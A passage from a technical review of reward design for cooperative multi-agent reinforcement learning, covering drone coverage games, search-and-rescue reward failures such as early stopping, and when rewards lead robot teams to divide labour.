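Gairing's rule improves the worst equilibrium but no longer guarantees that the best arrangement is an equilibrium. Suppose ten drones can each reach one site worth 100 and nine sites worth 6 each. Under his rule, each drone at the large site receives at least 6.4, so all ten go there and cover a value of 100 out of a possible 154.

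Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden worked out this trade-off in full, and the examples above suggest why it is unavoidable. A reward for joining an occupied site helps dislodge a badly placed teammate, but it can also draw an agent away from an empty site worth slightly less.

These guarantees hold for every possible map, so a team may do much better on a typical one. They also assume that the agents have settled at an equilibrium in which each reliably chooses one action, which learning agents may not do. Liu and colleagues separately prove a guarantee for a training procedure that adjusts action probabilities directly. On a fixed coverage problem, its average result is at least half of the best possible value, minus an error that shrinks with more updates. Their proof doesn't extend to the neural-network policies they tested.

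### When harsh competition helps

The best arrangement may require agents to choose different sites, which is difficult if they are identical and can't communicate. In 2018 Collet and Korman studied this case by assuming that all agents use the same probabilities. If each of n agents chooses site k with probability pₖ, and the site is worth vₖ, the average coverage is

Σₖ vₖ · [1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ].

They found that the sole-visitor rule leads to the best coverage that identical agents can achieve. A small increase in pₖ raises the team's average coverage by n · vₖ · (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹ per unit of probability. Under the sole-visitor rule, an agent that goes to site k is rewarded only if the other n − 1 agents stay away, so it earns an average of vₖ · (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the same expression without the factor n. At equilibrium, every site in use gives an agent the same average reward, so the team can't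 gain by shifting probability from one of these sites to another.

In the two-drone problem, the sole-visitor rule's average of 3.25 beats the equal split's 3, but harsher penalties reduce coverage. If both drones lose 1 whenever they meet, average coverage falls to 3.22, and if they lose 10, it falls to 3.08, because avoiding each other leads them to choose B too often. Collet and Korman proved that every rule for shared sites except the sole-visitor rule falls short of the best coverage for some set of site values.

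### When a better return means fewer landmarks covered

A team can also improve its return without improving its coverage. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks while avoiding collisions. The comparison included MAPPO, IPPO and DMARL-RSA, a form of independent learning in which each agent also learns its own shaping reward. The averages over three training runs were:

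| Method | Reported return | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 | 0.888 |

Akella suggests that MAPPO learned a sophisticated arrangement that reduced the total distance to the landmarks, while the other agents greedily pursued the nearest ones. Simpler explanations are possible.

A distance reward and a count of covered landmarks can rank teams differently. Suppose a landmark counts as covered when an agent is within 0.1 of it. If each of three agents stops 0.15 from its own landmark, the total distance is 0.45 and the team covers none. If two agents stand on their landmarks and the third is 1.0 away from its own, the total distance is 1.0 but the team covers two. The second team has done better if the task requires an agent at each landmark, even though its total distance is larger. Distance is still useful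 for training because it changes with small improvements that leave the count the same.

How the distances are summed also matters. The study's printed formula sums each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, so three agents could gather around one landmark and get a nearly perfect distance score, although they might collide. The usual version of this benchmark sums each landmark's distance to its nearest agent, which rewards spreading out. If the experiments used the printed formula, MAPPO's low coverage isn't surprising.

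The reported return also cannot be the task return, because MAPPO's score is positive and distances and collisions can only lower the task reward. The score must include some of the shaping, which gave 0.5 for each covered landmark and a further bonus for being near one. A team could collect the proximity bonus at every step without covering any landmarks.

The study is too small and inconsistent to establish a general limit on decentralised reward shaping. It uses one environment, and every method covered fewer than one landmark on average. Coverage with the learned shaping is 7.5% better than IPPO's in the text but 7.5% worse in the table. Akella also gives an effect size of 2.84 for the gap in return between MAPPO and DMARL-RSA, but the reported means and standard deviations imply about 42.

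## What rewards make a team find a hidden target?

A search team gets no reward from the task itself until it finds a target. Designers therefore add rewards that come more often or favour faster finds, and each has a typical failure. In the table, b is a bonus, c is a penalty, t is the current step and h is the length of the episode. "Observed" means that trained agents showed the failure in an experiment, and "inferred" means that the failure follows from the formula.

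| Reward | Simple form | Typical failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detection | +b when the team first detects a target | Going straight to where targets were in training | Observed |
| Target in view | +1 per step for each target in view | Staying with a found target while others remain hidden | Inferred |
| Early success | +b(1 − t/h) for a find | Choosing a quick site over a likelier one | Inferred |
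| Cost per step | −c | Giving up early | Early stopping observed, but probably for another reason |
| Less uncertainty | + the fall in uncertainty | Sweeping easy open ground or checking unlikely sites | Inferred |
| Novelty | + more for what is new to the agent | Clustering, and never gathering at a target | Observed |
| Revisiting | + more for places unseen for longer | Lingering in open areas with a wide view | Inferred |

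### Going where the targets used to be

In *AdverSAR*, Rahman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) trained two searchers on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, alongside an adversary that tried to delay them. The searchers earned a reward of 10 for each new target and another 10 for finding them all. They lost 0.1 per step, and 10 if they failed to finish.

In tests on a different map, the searchers headed straight for the targets' training positions and had not completed the search after 18,000 steps. The detection bonus had rewarded them for memorising target locations, which works only if the targets stay in the same places from one episode to the next.

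Rahman and colleagues then trained searchers on a map with no targets, giving them a reward of 1 each time one of them entered a cell that the team hadn't visited. These searchers found the targets in 290 steps on average with one set of target positions and 789 with another. The adversary's training reward changed too, so the searchers may have faced a weaker opponent. Searchers trained for coverage without an adversary took 1,625 and 1,302 steps, which is hard to explain and a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution. Changing the targets' positions between training episodes might also have fixed the problem, but the comparison didn't include this.

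### Rewarding speed

A bonus that shrinks with time can change which site has the highest expected reward. Take the earlier example of one drone with a three-hour deadline. The target is at a nearby site, one hour away, with probability 0.4, or at a distant site, three hours away, with probability 0.6. If the reward for finding the target at time t is 300(1 − 0.9t/h), where h is the deadline, the expected reward is 0.4 × 300 × 0.7 = 84 for the nearby site and 0.6 × 300 × 0.1 = 18 for the distant one. The drone goes to the nearby site, although it is more likely to find the target by the deadline at the distant one.

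A penalty per step can make searching worse than doing nothing if agents are allowed to stop. In the 900-cell grid from the earlier example, the first look has a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding the target. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 per look, the drone gains 0.006 on average from the bonus and loses 0.1 to the penalty. The chance rises as the drone rules out cells, but only to about 1 in 900 for the last cell, so the drone does best by stopping immediately.

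Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed early stopping when they trained pairs of agents to find objects in simulated buildings by sight, sound or both. An agent has to call "stop" near an object to mark it as found, and the episode ends if both agents call "stop" at once. In tasks with several objects, the standard team reward at each step is

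−0.02 + progress towards the targets − 0.2 for each agent that stops + 20 × (targets found)/(total targets),

where the last term applies only when the team finds a new target. With two targets, the first find earns 10 and the second 20, so the team has a strong reason to continue.

The largest building had three targets and a limit of 1,500 steps. The designers cut the penalty per step to 0.002 there and increased the weight on progress, but the agents still sometimes stopped after reaching the easier targets. A single agent that could see and hear stopped after 15 steps on average and never found all three. Pairs with vision alone used 129 steps and succeeded 19% of the time, while pairs in which both agents could see and hear used 625 steps and succeeded 26% of the time.

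The step cost probably doesn't explain why the agent stops, because it totals only 3 even over a full episode. Liu, Li and Amato attribute the stopping to the progress term, which penalises an agent for moving away from a target, even when it has to do so to get round a wall. By stopping, the agent avoids these penalties and keeps the progress reward it has already earned, since nothing subtracts that reward when the episode ends. Grześ's remedy for potential-based shaping removes this leftover term.

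### Rogue drones: searching and tracking

In some tasks, the team has to keep watching a target after finding it. In *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated teams of two or four pursuers guarding a 50-by-50-metre site against two intruders. The pursuers start in the middle, while the intruders start at random points on opposite edges and fly straight towards random points near the centre. At each of 30 steps, a pursuer stays put or moves 1 or 3 metres in one of four directions, and it detects any intruder within 5 metres.

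The team reward Gₜ is the number of intruders that at least one pursuer detects at step t. The difference reward for pursuer j is

Dₜ(j) = Gₜ − Gₜ without j's detections,

which is the number of intruders that only j detects. A pursuer flying around an empty corner therefore earns nothing when a teammate detects an intruder, whereas the team reward would give it 1.

Each pursuer was an independent Q-learner, and training lasted 100,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of detections per episode over 20 runs, with each intruder counted at most once per step. The percentages are relative to an optimal plan computed with the intruders' paths known in advance.

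| Team | Team reward | Difference reward | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pursuers | 30.28 (64.88%) | 33.96 (72.77%) | 46.67 |
| 4 pursuers | 37.55 (80.49%) | 44.20 (94.75%) | 46.65 |

The difference reward's advantage grows from 3.7 detections with two pursuers to 6.7 with four. This fits the explanation that the reward removes noise from teammates, since a larger team produces more noise. The optimal plan does no better with four pursuers than with two, so two are enough when the paths are known. The extra two help because real pursuers have to search.

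Valianti and colleagues also made heat maps of where four pursuers flew, from 1,000 episodes per reward after training. Pursuers trained with the difference reward searched the area more effectively, and their paths looked more like those of the optimal plan. The comparison is visual, and a heat map of average positions can't show whether two pursuers were in the same place at the same time. In one recorded episode, the four pursuers spread out in different directions. Two each found an intruder at step 11 and followed it, while the other two went back towards the centre, where intruders were likely to go.

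Following an intruder is part of this task, so the result doesn't show that a reward for targets in view suits ordinary search. If a rescue drone earned 1 per step for keeping a hiker in view, it could earn 20 by hovering for 20 steps. If it left to look for a second hiker and had a 30% chance of keeping that one in view for 15 steps, it would earn 4.5 on average. Rewarding each new detection instead removes this reason to stay.

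### Learning more without finding more

Rewarding a team for reducing uncertainty gives it feedback even when it finds nothing. The usual measure of uncertainty about the target's location is entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits, where pₖ is the probability that the target is at site k. Entropy is 0 when the team knows where the target is and highest when every site is equally likely.

But the look that reduces uncertainty most isn't always the one most likely to find the target. In the two-drone problem, the target is at A with probability 0.75 and at B with probability 0.25. Suppose one drone takes one look, with a 50% chance of detecting the target if it is there:

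| Look at | Chance of finding the target | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.20 bits |
| B | 0.125 | 0.29 bits |

An information reward sends the drone to B, even though a search of A is three times as likely to find the target. A miss at B earns reward because it makes the team more confident that the target is at A. A miss at A makes the two sites closer to equally likely, so the drone would be penalised for searching the better site and not finding the target.

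Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026), in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, use uncertainty differently, in a planner without reinforcement learning. The planner keeps an estimate and a variance for each 30-metre cell. For each decision, it uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random value for every nearby cell, based on that cell's estimate and variance, and favours routes through cells with high draws. Poorly known cells have a wide range of possible draws, so drones visit some of them without having to visit all.

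A look at a cell counts for less when trees hide the ground. Its weight is w = 1 − 0.665 × (share of the cell under trees), which is 1 in the open and 0.335 under complete cover. In the basic update, one look reduces a cell's variance from 1 to 1/(1 + w), which is 0.5 in the open and about 0.75 under complete cover. If a designer used this reduction directly as the training reward, the team would earn 0.5 for each open cell and about 0.25 for each fully covered one. The team would then do best to search the open ground first, even if a lost person was more likely to be in the forest. Multiplying the reward by the probability that the person is in the cell would reduce this problem.

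Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame tested the planner on three real missing-person cases from Yosemite, with a 40% chance of detection at the person's location. In a 1.5-square-kilometre search area, five drones took an average of 246 seconds to find the person, and ten took 137. In a 3.8-square-kilometre area, the average fell from 466 seconds with five drones to 161 with twenty, and the success rate rose from 75% to 91%. The planner was faster than a uniform sweep in every configuration. In one run, a drone flew over the person without detecting them, but a return visit three planning steps later succeeded. The uniform sweep had to repeat its whole route after a miss.

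Compared with starting with no information about likely places, the terrain-based estimates raised the success rate in the larger area but often didn't make the search faster. They may not have helped more because they are tiny compared with the random draws at the start. The initial estimates add up to 1 across about 1,700 cells in the smaller area, so they average 0.0006, while the random draws have a standard deviation of 1.

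### When it pays to go back

A drone may also need to return because a passage isn't finished. AdverSAR includes three exploration rewards, devised by Iqbal and Sha in 2019, that treat familiar places differently. Let fⱼ be the novelty of a place to agent j, measured as 1 divided by the number of times j has visited it. Suppose drone 1 has visited a cell four times and drone 2 has visited it once. Its novelty is 0.25 to drone 1 and 1 to drone 2, with an average of 0.625. The rewards for going there are:

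| Exploration reward | What agent i receives | Drone 1 | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The lowest novelty to any agent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covering | fᵢ if it is above the team's average, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Burrowing | fᵢ if it is below the team's average, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The minimum reward is high only in places that no agent has visited often. Covering rewards an agent for visiting places it has explored less than its teammates have. Burrowing rewards an agent for continuing in territory it has explored more than they have, not simply for following them.

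Finishing one passage before starting another can shorten a search in a building or maze, because a robot that leaves a passage half explored has to walk the explored half again later. Suppose a robot starts at a junction between two dead-end passages, each 10 cells long. If it finishes one passage before starting the other, it sees everything in 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 steps. If it turns back halfway along the first, explores the second and then returns to finish the first, it needs 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40. A preference for new cells alone may not stop the robot from turning back early, since both passages contain new cells.

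In AdverSAR, a higher-level learner chose which exploration reward the team followed. Rahman and colleagues report that searchers trained for coverage without an adversary used burrowing, which let them find dead ends quickly before spreading out. The researchers didn't measure how long the same searchers would have taken with each reward alone, so the time saved is unknown.

A moving target gives the team another reason to go back. Liu, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *PILOC*, trained agents to find randomly moving targets on 60 × 60 maps. Each agent receives

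new-cell reward + revisit reward + trail reward − collision penalty.

The new-cell reward is 0.5 for each open cell that the agent discovers. The revisit reward, when the agent finds no target, is

0.01 × Σ(1 + v/0.3) − 1,

where the sum covers the open cells in view and v rises from 0 to 0.3 with the time since the agent last saw the cell. A cell that has gone unseen for a long time therefore counts twice as much as one it has just seen. The trail reward encourages agents to avoid recently used routes. Each agent leaves a mark that fades by 2% per step, so it loses half its strength in about 34 steps and the route gradually becomes acceptable again.

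When the agent finds a target, it receives a flat 0.1 instead of the revisit reward, which is a fifth of what it earns for discovering one empty cell. If the agent sees an 11-by-11 square of open ground, it earns 0.21 when it has just seen all the cells and 1.42 when it has seen none of them for a long time. Finding a target can therefore reduce its reward for that step, and staying in a large hall can earn more than searching small rooms. These failures are inferred from the formula. During testing, a separate rule took over whenever an agent kept returning to the same position, which could have hidden some of this behaviour.

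With two agents, six targets and 250 steps, PILOC found every target on 95.6% of 250 test maps, compared with 87.2% for IPPO and 18.4% for a rule that sends agents to the edge of the explored area. Agents with neither the trail nor communication succeeded on 81.6% of maps. Adding only communication raised this to 88.8%, and adding only the trail raised it to 91.2%. Liu, Feng and Zhang never removed the revisit reward by itself, so its contribution is unknown. The agents probably succeeded by covering the maps well, since finding a target barely changes the reward.

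### When several agents must find the target together

Novelty rewards are less useful when one agent can't find a target alone. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) trained simulated rovers to observe distant sites. A site counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it at the same time, so a group that is one rover short earns nothing for that site. The team receives its reward at the end of the episode.

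In the baseline, each rover sought novelty individually. It earned log(1 + d), where d measures how far its current observation is from similar ones earlier in the episode. The results depended strongly on the task:

| Sites | Rovers needed at a site | Rovers in the team | Individual novelty-seeking | Chance of enough rovers at a given site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Moderate | 9.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | Moderate | 5.6% |
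| 2 | 5 | 10 | Moderate | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Failed | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Failed | 0.16% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Failed | 0.032% |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Failed | 0.0064% |

The last column is an illustration rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that each rover is at the site 20% of the time, independently of the others. Accidental success is much rarer when the required group is larger or the team has no spare rovers. Individual novelty-seeking failed in the one-site tasks even when the required group was only three rovers, so group size can't fully explain the failure.

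Heat maps for the five-rover, one-site task show the rovers rewarded for novelty clustering in the same regions and not spreading out towards the site. Each rover compared its observations only with its own history, so two rovers could both earn the full novelty reward for exploring the same place. A rover that reached the site had no reason to wait there, because its observations soon stopped being new.

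Aydeniz and colleagues replaced this reward with one that takes teammates into account. For rover i it starts from

rᵢ = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(oᵢ′ | o₋ᵢ),

where oᵢ is the rover's current observation, oᵢ′ is its previous one and o₋ᵢ is what its teammates observe now. The formula compares how likely the current and previous observations are, given the teammates' observations. To estimate this, the program counts how many of the rover's remembered observations are close to each. It sets the meaning of "close" using the whole team's observations.

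With this reward, the rovers learned to observe the site together in the one-site tasks and did better than the novelty-seekers in the two-site tasks. Aydeniz and colleagues ran each condition ten times and show the results as learning curves, without listing final scores. Adding a reward for individual novelty sped up learning in the two-site tasks. The best weight was usually 0.5, but only 0.1 in tasks where individual novelty-seeking had failed.

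It is less clear why the new reward works. Aydeniz and colleagues describe it as favouring observations that fit what the teammates are doing, but their training procedure reverses the sign, so the rover receives log(1 + e^(−rᵢ)), capped at 5. It earns about 1.48 if 2 remembered observations are close to the current one and 8 are close to the previous one, and 0.26 if those counts are swapped. The reward therefore still favours novelty, and teammates affect it only by changing which observations count as close. The program also multiplies the reward by a site's value when a rover comes within range, so some of the guidance comes from the task.

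### Self-interested searchers

*Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) studies what happens when each searcher wants to be the one who finds the target. In its model, k players look for a treasure hidden in one of M boxes, and each player opens one box in each of T rounds. The players know the probability f(x) that the treasure is in box x, but they can't communicate or see which boxes the others have opened. Opening the right box always reveals the treasure, and there is no penalty for moving between boxes.

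Only the first players to find the treasure can receive a reward. Under the sharing rule, they split the reward equally. Under the exclusive rule, a sole first finder receives 1, and players who tie for first receive nothing.

In a single round, the exclusive rule is the sole-visitor rule described earlier. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, worked out its equilibrium for players who all use the same probabilities. Each player opens box x with probability

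p(x) = 1 − α / f(x)^(1/(k−1)),

for the boxes worth using, where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-drone problem, adding a third drone lowers each one's probability of choosing A from 0.75 to 0.63, because a collision there becomes more likely.

When the search lasts several rounds, players can also steal finds from one another. Suppose four boxes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of holding the treasure, and two players have two rounds. In the best plan for the team, player 1 opens boxes 1 and 3 while player 2 opens boxes 2 and 4, so they always find the treasure. But player 2 can open box 3 in the first round, before player 1 reaches it, and box 2 in the second. This raises player 2's chance of finding the treasure from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the team's chance from 1 to 0.9.

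A difference reward for the whole search removes player 2's incentive to steal box 3. Without player 2, player 1 would succeed with probability 0.6. Player 2 adds 0.4 to that probability by following the plan, but only 0.3 by stealing box 3. Korman and Rodeh note that the exclusive rule matches each player's marginal contribution in one round but not in several.

Some games have no stable plans unless the players randomize. With three equally likely boxes, two players and two rounds, suppose player 1 opens box 1 and then box 2. Player 2 does best by opening box 2 and then box 3. Player 1 then does better by opening box 3 and then box 1, and so on. Whatever fixed plans the players start with, one of them gains by changing.

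Even so, Korman and Rodeh prove that every equilibrium under the exclusive rule achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best possible success probability. This is 75% for two players and approaches 63% for large teams. The sharing rule guarantees at least half. No other rule that treats the players alike has a better worst-case guarantee than the exclusive one, including rules that fine players for colliding or give more for early finds. The guarantee is stronger than the 50% for difference rewards in general covering games partly because every player here can open every box.

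The exclusive rule also has an equilibrium in which all players use the same randomised strategy. If players must use identical strategies and can't coordinate, this one gives both the highest chance of success by any deadline and the shortest expected search. These two aims conflicted for the drone with a nearby and a distant site, but they don't here because every box takes equally long to reach.

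Identical strategies also protect the team if a player drops out. If each player has its own boxes, losing one player leaves those boxes unopened. A similar failure occurred in AdverSAR, where Rahman and colleagues trained three searchers and then replaced one with an adversary. The other two still hadn't completed the search after 18,000 steps, partly because the replaced searcher had covered the right side of the map during training. Randomised searchers would overlap more, but no part of the map would depend on one of them.

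These guarantees don't cover sensors that miss, targets that move or searchers that share what they have seen. With an unreliable sensor, the designer has to distinguish a sole finder from a sole visitor. In the two-drone problem with a 50% chance of detection, rewarding a sole visitor wrongly splits the drones up. If the reward goes to a sole finder instead, a drone whose partner is going to A has a 0.1875 chance of being the only one to find the target there, compared with 0.125 at B. It therefore joins its partner at A, which is also better for the team.

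## When does a reward produce division of labour?

Agents in a team can take on different jobs because the reward favours it, or they can develop different habits that don't help the team. Tucker Balch's early robot experiments produced both results.

Balch, in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, trained teams of up to eight simulated robots to collect red and blue objects and deliver them to bins of the matching colour. Each robot chose among six ready-made skills, such as wandering, picking up a red object or carrying it to the red bin. Its choice depended on nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was holding a blue object. Each robot learned separately, by Q-learning, under one of three rewards:

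- Individual reward: a robot earns reward when it delivers an object.
- Team reward: every robot earns reward when any robot delivers an object.
- Shaped individual reward: a robot also earns reward for steps along the way, such as picking up an object and moving towards the bin.

Balch measured a team's diversity by grouping robots with similar policies and calculating −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the team in group i. A team of four robots scores 0 if they all have the same policy, 1 if they form two groups of two, and 2 if each robot is in its own group.

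Robots trained with either individual reward collected the most objects, about as many as robots using the best hand-written strategy, which gave every robot the same policy. Robots trained with the team reward performed worse and formed the most diverse teams. Overall, more diverse teams performed worse.

*Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) found the opposite in simulated soccer. Four robots learned to play against a team with a fixed, hand-written strategy. Each robot chose a skill based only on whether it was behind the ball. In either case it could move to the ball, get behind it or go to the back of the field, so there were nine possible policies. The team reward gave every robot 1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents scored. The individual reward gave these amounts only to the robot closest to the ball.

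| Reward | Average result | What the robots learned | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Won 6–4 | One forward, with the others split between goalkeeping and midfield | 1.5 |
| Individual | Lost 4–6 | Four forwards | 0 |

For each reward, the same pattern of roles appeared in all ten training runs. Under the individual reward, no robot stayed back, because a goalkeeper would lose reward for goals it let in and would rarely earn reward.

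In the foraging study, Balch suggests that soccer benefits from diversity because it needs a team, whereas one robot can forage alone. The starting points also differed. The foraging robots began with different random policies, and a noisy team reward may have preserved some of those differences. The soccer robots all began with the same values, so their roles must have developed during learning.

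### Robots that wait and robots that help

In *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems*, Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa studied a task that no robot can do alone. Two to six simulated robots look for four sticks in the ground. One robot can pull a stick only partway out, so it holds on and waits for a second robot to pull it out the rest of the way. If no help comes within its waiting time, it lets go and resumes its search. The waiting time is the only thing each robot learns.

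Long waits are risky when there are no more robots than sticks, because every robot can end up holding a different stick, leaving none free to help. In one run, four robots that all started with a waiting time of 210 seconds split into two groups, one with long waits and one with short waits. Teams whose robots could learn different waiting times generally did as well as or better than teams with a single shared time.

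Li and colleagues found no significant difference between rewarding each robot for its own successful pulls and rewarding all of them for the team's pulls. Every successful pull by a robot also counted for the team, so the two rewards favoured much the same behaviour.

Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa (2004), in *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, used 16 sticks and 6 to 24 robots. The results changed in a version with longer sticks, which robots had to pull out in four stages. In this version, robots learned better with the team reward than with the individual reward, which a robot received for passing a stick to the next robot, even if the stick later fell back.

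In the other version, the sticks were heavier and four robots had to pull on a stick together. In small teams, the individual reward now worked better. Under the team reward, all the robots settled on waits of about 300 seconds. Li and colleagues think the noisier individual reward helped by pushing robots away from this uniform behaviour.

They also separate specialisation from diversity. Their measure multiplies a team's diversity by the correlation between diversity and performance during learning. Differences that don't improve performance therefore add little to the score, and harmful ones make it negative. In the original task, diversity stayed roughly constant as the team grew, but specialisation fell to about zero or below with six robots, because there were then more robots than sticks and one was always free to help.

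*Specialization as an optimal strategy under varying external conditions* (2009), a mathematical analysis of the same task, found that a swarm with a single, well-chosen type of robot can achieve maximum productivity while conditions stay constant. In the Caltech simulations, by contrast, small mixed teams often beat the best uniform teams even though conditions didn't change. The results may differ because the analysis models the swarm as a whole, while the Caltech study simulates each robot.

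### Learning a separate reward for each agent

Designers can also let each agent learn an extra reward of its own. Liu, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, using two agents in a small grid world called Food-Shelter. Food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and each item the agents gather earns the team a reward of 1. Their shelter breaks with probability 0.3 per step, and the team loses 1 for every step the shelter is broken. Ideally, one agent gathers food while the other stays at the shelter to repair it.

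Before each move, an agent plans by simulating possible futures a few steps ahead. It evaluates them with

team reward + θ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since it last visited that location. A positive θ encourages exploration and a negative θ encourages staying in familiar places. Each agent adjusts its θ during the run to increase the team reward.

Typically, one agent learned a small positive θ, which helped it find food, and the other learned one near or slightly below zero, which helped it stay at the shelter. The pair did slightly better than agents that shared one learned θ, and much better than agents with the plain team reward.

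In a second game, Pursuit, two agents had to trap a prey in a corner. The task had no obvious separate jobs, and both agents usually learned similar values of θ. Here the shared θ worked better than separate ones.

In Food-Shelter, agents that planned far enough ahead specialised at least as much with the plain team reward as with separate learned rewards. The learned rewards mainly made up for short-sighted planning.

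### How the reward combines effort

These results suggest that division of labour depends less on which agent receives the reward than on whether the task benefits from dividing the work. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) analyses when a task has this benefit.

Suppose agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j, and each agent's efforts add up to at most 1. The team reward is

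R = U(T₁, T₂, …, T_M).

Here Tⱼ combines all the agents' efforts on task j into a task score, and U combines the M task scores into the team reward. All of these functions are symmetric in their inputs and never decrease when an input increases.

The heterogeneity gain is the highest R the team can reach when agents may divide their effort differently from one another, minus the highest R it can reach when they must all divide it the same way. If the gain is zero, specialists have no advantage.

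Whether there is a gain depends on how Tⱼ and U respond to inequality. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when its inputs become more unequal but keep the same total. It is Schur-concave if it never rises. For example, two agents can put efforts of (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5) into a task:

| Function | Efforts of (1, 0) | Efforts of (0.5, 0.5) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
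| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.41 | Schur-concave |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | Both |

For longer lists, one list is at least as unequal as another with the same total if its largest number is at least as big, its two largest add up to at least as much, and so on. A strictly Schur-convex function rises whenever its inputs become more unequal.

The first theorem applies when there are at least two agents and two tasks, every task score is strictly Schur-convex, and the team reward rises whenever any task score rises. Specialists then have an advantage, meaning that the heterogeneity gain is positive, unless every best plan for identical agents puts all of their effort into a single task.

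The proof starts with identical agents that split their effort, then reallocates that effort among them. Suppose three agents each divide their effort equally between two tasks. Now let one work only on the first task and another only on the second, while the third still splits its effort. Each task still receives a total effort of 1.5, but the individual efforts are now (1, 0, 0.5) in some order instead of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This raises both task scores and the team reward.

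If each task score is the sum of squared efforts and the team reward is the sum of the task scores, all three agents can work on one task and earn 3, which no division of labour can beat. If the team reward is the sum of the square roots of the task scores, agents that all split their effort the same way earn about 1.73, whatever the split. Two agents on one task and one on the other earn √2 + 1, or about 2.41.

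The second theorem shows that specialists gain nothing if every task score is Schur-concave. In any plan, dividing the effort on each task equally among the agents keeps the total effort on that task the same and does not lower its score, so identical agents can match any team of specialists.

The third theorem applies when U is strictly Schur-convex. Suppose task scores are never negative, a task that receives no effort scores zero, and the scores always add up to the same total. Then U is highest when one task has the whole total. The agents can achieve this by all working on the same task, so having specialists again brings no gain. This argument fails if a plan can change the total as well as its distribution across tasks.

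### Four agents and four tasks

Amir and colleagues work out the gain for several simple rewards. The table gives the results for four agents and four tasks when agents can split their effort. The last column shows the average gain in experiments where teams with separate networks competed against teams that shared one network.

| Task score | Team reward | Best result if agents may differ | Best result if identical | Gain | Learned gain |
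|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Average task score | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.72 |
| Highest effort | Lowest task score | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.69 |
| Highest effort | Highest task score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Average effort | Average task score | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.00 |

In the first row, one fully committed agent is enough for each task. Four specialists can take one task each, so every task scores 1. Identical agents each split a total effort of 1 across the tasks in the same way, so the four task scores add up to 1 and average 1/4. In the third row, only the best task counts, so all four agents can reach the maximum by working on the same task and have no reason to specialise.

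The gain of 3/4 comes from the direct calculation. The first theorem doesn't prove it, because the highest effort isn't strictly Schur-convex. Efforts of (1, 0.5, 0) are more unequal than efforts of (1, 0.25, 0.25), but both have a maximum of 1.

If each agent must choose one whole task, the gain in the first row is still 3/4, and the experiments reproduced it exactly. This gain depends on identical agents making the same choice. Four agents that share one policy but choose uniformly at random would cover 68% of the tasks on average, which would reduce the specialists' advantage to 32 percentage points. A designer who compares specialists with a shared policy should therefore check whether the shared policy can randomise.

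### What this means for coverage and search

One-off coverage resembles the first row of the table. Each site needs only one visit, and the values of the visited sites add up. In the two-drone problem, specialists earn 4 by taking one site each, while drones that always make the same choice earn at most 3.

The sites' unequal values can go into the task scores, which may differ from one task to another, but not into U, which has to treat all task scores alike. Amir and colleagues put such values into the task scores for a game in which players divide troops between battlefields of different value.

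Coverage favours specialists less clearly when agents can share a job. Four cleaners can clean four rooms by taking one room each or by each cleaning a quarter of every room. Each room's score depends only on the total effort it receives, so the second theorem applies and specialists gain nothing. In practice, walking between rooms would waste time and favour one cleaner per room. The theory considers only the reward, and how movement affects the gain remains an open question.

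Amir and colleagues don't analyse searches for hidden targets, but their approach suggests that specialists have an advantage in them when the sensor is perfect. The drones have to choose sites before they know where the target is, so search is then the same as coverage, with each site's value equal to its probability of containing the target. This differs from the case where only the best task counts, even though only one drone needs to find the target.

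An unreliable sensor weakens this advantage. If looks fail independently, the chance of detection at a site depends on how many looks it receives, no matter which drones take them. Drones that could divide their looks freely and move instantly would gain nothing by specialising. When each drone must take one whole look at a time, both should start at A if a single look has less than a two-thirds chance of detecting a target that is there, as calculated earlier.

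### Goals, tag and football

Amir and colleagues also tested their predictions in three simulated games where agents have to move around, again comparing separate networks with one shared network.

In goal capture, two agents move towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on its relative distance from that goal. In tag, two agents chase two opponents around obstacles, and an agent's effort on an opponent is 1 once it catches that opponent. In football, one agent should take the ball towards the goal while the other blocks an opponent.

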